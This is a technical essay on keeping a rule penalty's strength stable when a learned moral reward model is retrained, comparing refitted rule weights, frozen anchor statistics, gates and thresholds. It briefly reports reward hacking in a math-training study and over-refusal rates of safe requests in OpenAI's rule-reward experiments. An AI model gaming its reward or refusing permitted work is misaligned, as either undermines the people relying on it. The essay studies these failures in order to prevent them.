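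Running averages, including PopArt with a separate head for each term, can give the wrong scale for the learned scores while they adjust to a new scorer. Suppose the learned scores have a standard deviation of 1 and the new scorer adds 10 to all of them. Halfway through the adjustment, the running statistics weight old and new scores equally, so the estimated standard deviation is about 5.1. Each point of learned score then has only a fifth of its usual influence. With β = 0.0003, the estimate takes about 20,000 updates to return to within 10% of the correct value. Ackermann and colleagues reset the value network and the optimizer whenever they changed scorers, and a developer using PopArt could reset its statistics at the same time. Running averages also don't cancel constants that differ from prompt to prompt.

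When a sigmoid converts moral scores to probabilities, retraining that widens the gap between two scores can narrow the gap between their probabilities. For example, doubling the scores of A and B from 1 and 4 to 2 and 8 reduces the gap between their probabilities from 0.25 to 0.12, so the same rule penalty has more weight in the choice between them.

Z-scoring limits the effect of a longer tail but doesn't remove it. Suppose a group consists of A with a score of 1, B with a score of 4 and two rude responses that keep the secret and score 0. With w = 1 and k = 0.85, B loses 1.96 relative to A for its violation after z-scoring and gains 1.83 for its higher moral score, so A wins. If a new scorer raises B to 10 and leaves the other scores unchanged, B gains 2.14 and wins. The difference between A and the rude responses also shrinks from 0.61 to 0.24, so training rewards the assistant less for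 being polite. Ranking would cancel this change, but it would also treat a tiny lead and a huge one alike.

Canceling a stretch in the moral scores is a mistake when the stretch is justified. Suppose a developer moves an assistant from an office to a hospital, where revealing or keeping a secret can affect whether someone lives. Annotators who rate responses by how much harm they prevent double the differences between their ratings, and the retrained scorer learns this. Z-scoring within each group removes the doubling, so the results are the same as before the move. A running average also removes it once the average has adjusted, but preserves part of an increase that affects only some prompts. If the differences double on a tenth of the prompts, score differences on those prompts still count for about 1.75 times as much as before.

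Cleaner labels could have produced the same doubling in the scores. A formula that uses only the scores would cancel the doubling in both cases or in neither, so the developer has to find out why the labels changed.

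## Ways to hold the trade-off fixed

Z-scoring both terms cancels a stretch in the learned scores, but it also cancels λ, and the break-even gap then shifts with the responses the policy produces. To keep a rule's strength the same from one scorer to the next, developers can instead refit the rule weights to each new scorer, convert every scorer's output to one fixed scale, or use a gate so that the two terms never trade off against each other.

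### Fitting the rule weights to examples

OpenAI's Rule Based Rewards, published in 2024, get their weights from ranked examples. According to OpenAI's *Improving Model Safety Behavior with Rule-Based Rewards*, the company has used the method since it launched GPT-4. The total reward is

R_total = R_learned + Σ wᵢ·φᵢ

where R_learned is the score from the learned reward model, φᵢ is a feature such as the probability that a response is judgmental, and wᵢ is its weight. Mu and colleagues used 20 features for requests that the chatbot should flatly refuse, 23 for those it should decline gently and 18 for those it should answer.

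To fit the weights, they had a language model write four responses of known quality to each prompt. For a request that calls for refusal, these were a perfect refusal, two flawed ones and one response with the disallowed content. The written policy determines the ranking, so nobody has to compare the responses by hand. The weights then minimize a hinge loss, averaged over all pairs:

max(0, 1 + R_total(worse) − R_total(better))

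The loss for a pair is zero once the better response leads by at least 1 point, called the margin. Below that, the loss grows with the shortfall. Weight decay pulls every weight toward zero, so the weights grow little beyond what the ranking requires. OpenAI says it keeps the rule term no stronger than necessary so that the learned reward model can still influence things like writing style.

With so few weights to fit, about 300 prompts per category were enough for a low error rate, and the fitting takes a couple of minutes on a laptop. Developers can check the result before any reinforcement learning by counting how often the total reward ranks a flawed response above the ideal one. With the largest language model as grader, this happened in 0.3% of comparisons for flat refusals and 1.5% for requests the chatbot should answer. With the smallest grader, the rates were 5.2% and 32.7%, so fitting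 the weights well can't make up for poor features.

Mu and colleagues compared the fitted weights with weights they set by hand. The hand-set weights were 1 for an ideal response, 1/3 for one with minor style faults, −1/3 for an unacceptable or illogical one, and −1 for disallowed content. The researchers also tried weights ten times as large.

| Rule weights | Responses without disallowed content | Safe requests not refused | Refusals in the ideal style |
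|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted | 94.5% | 93.7% | 76.7% |
| Set by hand | 96.2% | 90.3% | 2.9% |
| Set by hand, times 10 | 98.6% | 87.7% | 67.5% |

The paper's appendix prints the headings of the first two columns in the reverse order. This appears to be a mistake, because the appendix also reports that hand-set weights generally led to more refusals of safe requests but could make the chatbot safer.

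Multiplying the hand-set weights by ten works like raising λ, and it made the chatbot both safer and more likely to refuse harmless requests. The differences in results between the fitted and tenfold weights are well outside the standard errors of 0.5 to 1.6 points, but the 1.7-point safety difference between the fitted and smaller hand-set weights is not. The problem of scale is clearest in the style column. The smaller hand-set weights put an ideal refusal only 0.67 points above one with minor faults, and the learned reward model probably preferred the faulty style by more than that. The tenfold weights widen the gap to 6.7 points.

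I would not read the table as a pure test of size, though.

The hand-set weights apply only to broad classes of response and are the same for every kind of request. The fitted weights also cover individual faults.

In AutoRule, Wang and Xiong add the share of satisfied rules to the learned score without fitting a weight. With 20 rules, breaking one would lower the total by 0.05 points, and breaking all of them would lower it by 1. If a retrained scorer doubled its scores, every rule would count half as much relative to the learned score.

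### Refitting for a new scorer

The hinge loss includes the learned score, so the fitted weights suit only the scorer used to fit them. In the example of the kept confidence, where A scores 1 and B scores 4, λ must be at least 4 to rank A above B with a margin of 1. If a new scorer doubles both scores, B leads by 6 before the penalty, and a λ of 4 is too small to rank A first. Refitting raises λ to 7. Before refitting, the developer only has to rescore the stored examples, because the rule features haven't changed.

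Mu and colleagues added rule rewards to three learned reward models with different leanings. Each row compares training without and with the rule rewards.

| Learned reward model | Responses without disallowed content | Safe requests not refused |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on helpfulness only | 89.2% → 94.5% | 95.6% → 93.7% |
| Also trained on human safety ratings | 99.3% → 96.2% | 75.3% → 91.7% |
| Also trained on outdated safety data | 96.8% → 97.9% | 80.1% → 90.8% |

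(In the last row, the appendix headings match the main text as printed, so the figures keep their printed order.)

The rules made the permissive model more cautious and the two overcautious ones more willing to answer. Each reward model presumably had its own fitted weights, since the procedure takes the reward model as an input. But no run paired a new reward model with old weights, so the experiment doesn't measure how much refitting contributes. In another run, the researchers used only the rule rewards on safety prompts. The chatbot still avoided disallowed content in 94.1% of responses and refused only 8.7% of safe requests, so the rules accounted for most of the combined reward's effect on those prompts.

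The margin is also in the scorer's units. Before the scores doubled, λ was 4 and B's lead was 3, so multiplying the scores by 1.33 would have made the lead equal to λ. After refitting, λ is 7 and the lead is 6, so a further factor of 1.17 is enough. The same protection would require a margin of 2, and so a λ of 8. If a scorer returned 0.1 for A and 0.4 for B, a margin of 1 would set λ at 1.3, more than four times the lead. A developer can keep the protection constant by setting the margin as a fraction of the scores' spread. Weight decay needs the same adjustment, because at a fixed strength it pulls harder on the larger weights that a stretched scorer needs.

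Refitting preserves the ranking of the examples, but not necessarily the exchange rate. Suppose the designer wants the assistant to reveal a secret to warn others when someone has confided a plan for suicide, and the warning scores 7 points higher than silence. Ranking the warning first with a margin of 1 requires λ to be at most 6. Together with the first example, this limits λ to between 4 and 6. If the scores double but the margin stays at 1, the range becomes 7 to 13. Without examples of justified violations, only weight decay keeps λ low.

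Weight decay can also make λ too small. If a new scorer already scores A at least one point above B, the hinge loss is zero without any penalty, and weight decay shrinks λ toward zero. Enforcing the rule then depends entirely on the scorer, even for tempting violations that the policy finds later. Setting a minimum for λ would prevent this.

*Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (2026) describes how a policy can exploit weights that were fitted once. Its reward used eight explicit features, including length, and was trained to distinguish expert responses from the model's own. With the weights frozen, average response length grew from 574 to 1,480 tokens because longer responses scored higher. Refitting the weights on recent responses during training suppressed this growth. Rule weights could fail in a similar way, since the violations in the synthetic examples may earn less reward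 than those a policy finds for itself. But refitting during training also keeps changing λ.

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-head Reward Aggregation Guided by Entropy*, object that learned weights often generalize poorly and need recalibrating for each new dataset. They instead give less weight to rules whose ratings have high entropy, meaning the ratings are spread evenly over the possible values. Across ten safety rules on one dataset, a rule's entropy had a correlation of −0.96 with its accuracy in picking the response people preferred. This is a sensible way to find unreliable rules, but it doesn't address scale, because doubling every rating leaves the entropy unchanged. It also doesn't measure importance, since a rule can be reliable without being important.

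Fitting also requires examples to which the rule is relevant. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) uses rankings from a language model to fit weights for a rubric of behaviors. Many of the rubric's 329 items rarely or never came up in the experiments, so the data contained little information about their weights. Mu and colleagues avoided this problem by having a model write examples of violations.

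### A frozen scale for the learned score

Another approach standardizes the learned score and leaves the rule penalty alone:

U = w·(s − m)/d − λ·v

Here m and d are the mean and standard deviation of the learned scores on an anchor set, a fixed collection of responses. Developers rescore the anchor set and recompute m and d only when they replace the scorer.

With w = 1, λ is the number of anchor standard deviations that offset one violation. If λ is 2.5 and the anchor scores are normally distributed, an average response would have to improve enough to score higher than 99.4% of the anchor responses to make up for breaking the rule. People can discuss this trade-off without knowing the scorer's units.

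The next table applies this to the kept confidence. Under the old scorer, the anchor responses have a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 2, so a λ of 2.5 gives the original 5-point penalty.

| Scorer | Raw scores of A and B | Anchor mean and standard deviation | Total for A | Total for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old scorer | 1 and 4 | 2 and 2 | −0.5 | −1.5 |
| Constant of 3 added | 4 and 7 | 5 and 2 | −0.5 | −1.5 |
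| Stretched by 2 | 2 and 8 | 4 and 4 | −0.5 | −1.5 |
| Longer upper tail | 1 and 7 | 2.3 and 2.2 | −0.59 | −0.36 |

The frozen scale cancels the constant and the stretch completely, so the assistant keeps the secret. It doesn't cancel the longer tail, because few anchor responses lie in the part of the scale that grew. In that row, d rises only from 2 to 2.2 while B's lead doubles, so the assistant learns to reveal the secret.

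Unlike a running average, the anchor statistics don't depend on how often the policy breaks the rule or how spread out its scores are. They can also preserve a justified change. In the earlier hospital example, if annotators double the differences only between hospital responses, an anchor set of office conversations leaves d unchanged, so the doubled differences, reflecting the larger stakes, keep their full effect on the objective. Cleaner labels would spread out the office scores too, and the rescaling would cancel that increase.

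An anchor set should contain several responses to each prompt so that d can be measured within prompts. Measuring d this way excludes shifts between prompts, which, as *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* points out, don't affect the best policy.

Some uses of the score, such as thresholds, also need a meaningful zero. *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a standard solution in economics, setting the reward of a reference action, such as doing nothing, to zero. For a chatbot, the reference could be a plain, adequate reply to each prompt. A second reference can set the unit. To combine benchmark results, *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) sets a weaker model's score to 0 and a stronger model's score to 1, and allows values outside that range. The report adds that its combined scores are comparable only while the references stay the same.

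### Precedents for frozen statistics

Researchers have used parts of this method for other purposes. *Evaluating Reward Model Generalization via Pairwise Maximum Discrepancy Competitions* (2026) rescales several reward models on one fixed collection of responses, so that each model's lowest score becomes 0 and its highest becomes 1. This doesn't affect the pairwise preferences the paper then computes, because it never changes which of two responses a model scores higher. It would matter if a fixed penalty were added to the scores, because the two most extreme responses would then determine the unit. A unit based on the standard deviation would be less sensitive to those two responses.

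*Dream2Reward* (2026), a paper on robots that handle objects, estimates the mean and standard deviation of each reward before training and then holds them fixed so that the reward for a given action stays the same throughout training.

In *PerturbCellRL*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a model to predict how cells respond to drugs and genetic changes. They standardized only one part of the reward, a score for how well the generated cells match the real population. They left the two penalties, for cells that look abnormal or show too little response, on their own scale of 0 to 1, with cut-offs calibrated on held-out real cells. The reward is the z-scored match minus the weighted penalties.

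Adding the penalties made the generated cells look more normal in all four test settings, compared with training on the match alone. In three of the four, it also slightly worsened the match, measured by energy distance, a standard measure of the difference between two populations. Both terms therefore influenced the result. However, Wu and colleagues z-scored the match within each group of samples instead of using frozen statistics, so a penalty still counted for more raw points in groups where match scores varied widely.

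None of these precedents combines a frozen scale with a moral score and a rule penalty. The arithmetic holds if retraining adds a constant to the scores or stretches their scale, but how often real retraining changes the shape of the scale is an open empirical question.

### How an anchor set ages

An anchor set describes the responses that were typical when developers collected it. *Frontis-MA1* (2026), on training a model to do machine-learning engineering, reports a related problem with fixed score limits, which can be much wider than the range of the current policy's scores. Two programs of clearly different quality then get nearly the same reward, so the paper uses limits that adapt to the scores available for each task.

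The same can happen to a moral score. Suppose its standard deviation is 2 across the anchor responses but only 0.25 across the trained policy's responses. A penalty of 2.5 anchor standard deviations is 5 points, which equals 20 of the policy's standard deviations. The designer's chosen exchange rate still holds, but the moral score has very little influence in any group that contains a violation. Adaptive limits would restore that influence by changing the exchange rate, so the designer has to decide whether the influence or the fixed rate matters more.

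Retraining can cause a different error. A new scorer that learned mainly from recent responses may give all the old anchor responses similarly low scores. If their standard deviation falls from 2 to 1 while B still leads A by 3 points, the lead becomes 3 anchor standard deviations, which outweighs a λ of 2.5. The opposite error can occur if the anchor responses leak into the scorer's training data, because the scorer may then score them unusually far apart, which makes d too large and the rule too strict.

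Developers can replace an old anchor set without changing the trade-off if they score both sets with the same scorer and adjust λ to match. If d is 2 on the old set and 1.25 on the new one, λ has to rise from 2.5 to 4 to keep λ × d at 5 raw points. Doing this before switching to the next scorer keeps the two changes separate.

### Gates and bounded scores

A gate can remove the exchange rate altogether. The simplest version for a moral objective counts the learned score only if the response keeps the rule:

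U = 1 + s if v = 0, and U = 0 if v = 1

If s is never negative, a response that follows the rule earns at least 1 and one that breaks it earns 0. No learned score can therefore offset a violation, even if retraining rescales or reorders the scores.

The gate works only if s is never negative. If a new scorer subtracts 3 from every score, A's score becomes −2 and its total −1, while B's total stays at 0, so the assistant learns to reveal the secret. In an ordinary weighted sum, the added constant would cancel out when the totals are compared, but with this gate it does not. Squashing the scores to between 0 and 1 solves the problem but introduces the saturation that affects all such scores.

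When learned scores are bounded, a penalty can also act as an absolute rule. *Residual Reward Models* (2025) adds a learned correction between −1 and 1 to a reward written by a person or another model. Two corrections can differ by at most 2, so a penalty above 2 would always outweigh that difference. The paper treats this as a danger, because a written reward with a very large spread would be impossible to correct, and so divides the written reward by its standard deviation whenever that exceeds 1. For a rule with λ = 5 that 20% of responses break, this would cut the penalty to 2.5, so a designer who wants an absolute rule should leave that step out.

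A gate also prevents a high moral score from justifying an exception to the rule. With the formula above, the assistant would keep a confided suicide plan secret however highly the scorer rated warning someone. The designer has to write such exceptions into the rule.

### Making an easy reward conditional

*GDPO* tested a gate on mathematics problems, where lowering the weight on a length limit had done little to prioritize accuracy. With the gate, a response earned the length reward only if its answer was also correct. These are the AIME results for the 7-billion-parameter model.

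| Training | Accuracy | Over the length limit |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.4% | 85.6% |
| GRPO, separate length reward | 50.2% | 2.1% |
| GRPO, conditional length reward | 53.3% | 29.2% |
| GDPO, separate length reward | 53.1% | 0.2% |
| GDPO, conditional length reward | 57.7% | 12.3% |

Only GDPO with the gate beat the untrained model's accuracy. Across five benchmarks, the gate raised GDPO's accuracy on three, lowered it on one and left it unchanged on one, but over-long responses became more common on all five. GRPO benefited less from the gate, which raised its accuracy on AIME but lowered it on three other benchmarks. The gate shifted priority toward correct answers, but this improved results only with a suitable normalization.

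In this experiment, the easy reward depended on the hard one. A gate for a moral rule would usually make the learned moral score depend on the rule, which is the easier term because an assistant can follow most rules by refusing to talk. Such a gate doesn't stop the policy from converging on refusals unless the scorer rates them poorly.

### Comparing only the responses that pass

*PAPO* (Tan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested a gate much closer to the one a moral objective needs. A program checks whether each answer to a math problem is correct, and a language model rates the reasoning as 0, 0.5 or 1. The program's verdict corresponds to the rule, and the rating to the moral score.

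Training on the ratings alone led to reward hacking. Accuracy on OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems, first rose to 44.0%. Responses then grew longer, and accuracy later fell from 29.6% to 2.4% within 100 steps while the reward reached its maximum. The researchers compared several ways to combine the ratings with correctness.

| Reward | Best accuracy |
|---|---|
| Correctness alone | 46.3% |
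| Correctness multiplied by the rating | 46.7% |
| Separately z-scored, with ratings compared over all responses | 49.6% |
| Separately z-scored, with ratings compared among correct responses only | 51.3% |

Multiplication prevented the collapse but brought almost no improvement, which Tan and colleagues attribute to the shared normalization. In groups with both right and wrong answers, the difference in correctness obscured the differences in reasoning. Their own method, in the last row, gives each response a z-score for correctness and each correct response a second z-score for reasoning. It beat training on correctness alone in 28 of 30 comparisons across five models.

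The method also keeps the learned term useful when every response in a group satisfies the rule. With correctness alone, the share of responses that contributed nothing to training rose from about 40% to 69% as more groups became entirely correct. With the full method, it was about 44%. But normalization also amplifies a scorer's errors in these entirely correct groups. When Tan and colleagues replaced the ratings with random numbers, the model did worse than with correctness alone.

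*Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* (2026), on training agents to repair software, describes a safeguard against such noise. The safeguard compares each attempt only with others that had the same outcome, z-scores the results, suppresses values close to zero and limits the rest to a fixed range.

Adding the two z-scores doesn't always rank every response that keeps the rule above those that break it. In a group of eight, even the worst response that keeps the rule ranks above the violators. In a group of 16 with four violations, keeping the rule raises a response's total by 2.31, but an exceptionally low moral score can lower it by up to 3.32, enough to put it below the violators. A developer can prevent this by limiting the moral z-score. Tan and colleagues also note that nobody has tested the method with learned reward models, which include moral scorers.

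### A veto on the learned score

Ban, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards*, combined gates with an image preference score learned from about 5 million human votes. Checklists also test whether an image contains what the user requested and whether it adds anything unwanted. The checklist for unwanted additions counts only when a language model has labeled the request as strict, since an extra figure or some flowers would be acceptable if the user asked for an Impressionist country road.

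They also built detectors for garbled text and unwanted photorealism, two faults that training had encouraged. A detector can lower the reward directly, or it can act as a veto that removes a positive preference z-score but leaves a negative one unchanged. The table shows how often a judge model preferred the trained model's images to the original model's, for each of two preference scorers.

| Version | Their own scorer | PickScore, a public scorer |
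|---|---|---|
| Checklist for unwanted additions on all requests | 60.5% | 52.0% |
| The same checklist on strict requests only | 64.2% | 58.1% |
| Strict requests only, detectors as an added term | 52.6% | 41.9% |
| Strict requests only, detectors as a veto | 63.5% | 57.1% |

The veto did much better than the added term. Ban and colleagues attribute this to avoiding a fault earning nothing under a veto, so the policy can't collect reward just by satisfying the detectors. But the version with no detectors, in the second row, did slightly better than the veto on this measure. The results come from one training run per version, using the best of five checkpoints, so small differences mean little.

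A veto also stops a violation from earning an above-average score, but it doesn't always place the violation below a dull response that keeps the rule. If A keeps the rule with a z-score of −0.5 and B breaks it with a z-score of 1, the veto lowers B to 0, and B still wins. A moral rule would need a penalty as well, though a smaller one than before, because the veto limits how far ahead a violation can be.

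The gate can misclassify requests. Two of the researchers labeled 400 requests without seeing the model's labels, and they agreed with the model 89.5% of the time on whether a request was strict. About one request in ten could therefore get the wrong treatment, even if the designer balanced the rewards carefully.

### Thresholds on a learned score

A program that checks a rule gives the same verdict whichever moral scorer is used, but a gate that depends on a learned score may not. Meta trained its 2023 chatbot Llama 2-Chat with one learned scorer for safety and another for helpfulness, both with outputs between 0 and 1. The reward was the safety score if the prompt was tagged as risky or the safety score was below 0.15, and the helpfulness score otherwise. Meta then converted the chosen score back to a logit and whitened it (z-scoring, for a single score) to stabilize training and balance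 the reward against the KL penalty.

The formula never adds the two scores, so it has no λ. Their scales still matter because two responses to the same prompt can get their scores from different scorers. If the prompt isn't tagged, for example, an unsafe response with a safety score of 0.14 has a logit of −1.82, while a safe but unhelpful response with a helpfulness score of 0.1 has a logit of −2.20. The unsafe response therefore gets the higher reward.

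On Meta's safety test set, 89% of the responses the threshold flagged were unsafe, but it caught only 55% of all unsafe responses. Tagging risky prompts meant that the safety score was still used in some of the cases the threshold missed.

Retraining the safety scorer would change which responses a threshold of 0.15 flags. If the new scorer doubled every logit, the threshold would flag everything that the old scorer had put below 0.30. If it added 1 to every logit instead, the threshold would flag only what had been below 0.06. For a response near the threshold, even a small drift in the safety score can switch which scorer sets its reward, and so change that reward abruptly.

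An anchor set can keep such a gate stable. A developer can set the threshold so that a chosen share of the anchor responses, say 5%, scores below it, rather than fixing it at 0.15. As long as a new scorer preserves the ranking, the same anchor responses stay on each side of the threshold, even if the new scores have the longer tail that a frozen mean and standard deviation can't correct for. If the new scorer changes the ranking, some anchor responses will cross the threshold, and people can read those to decide whether the new scorer is right about them.
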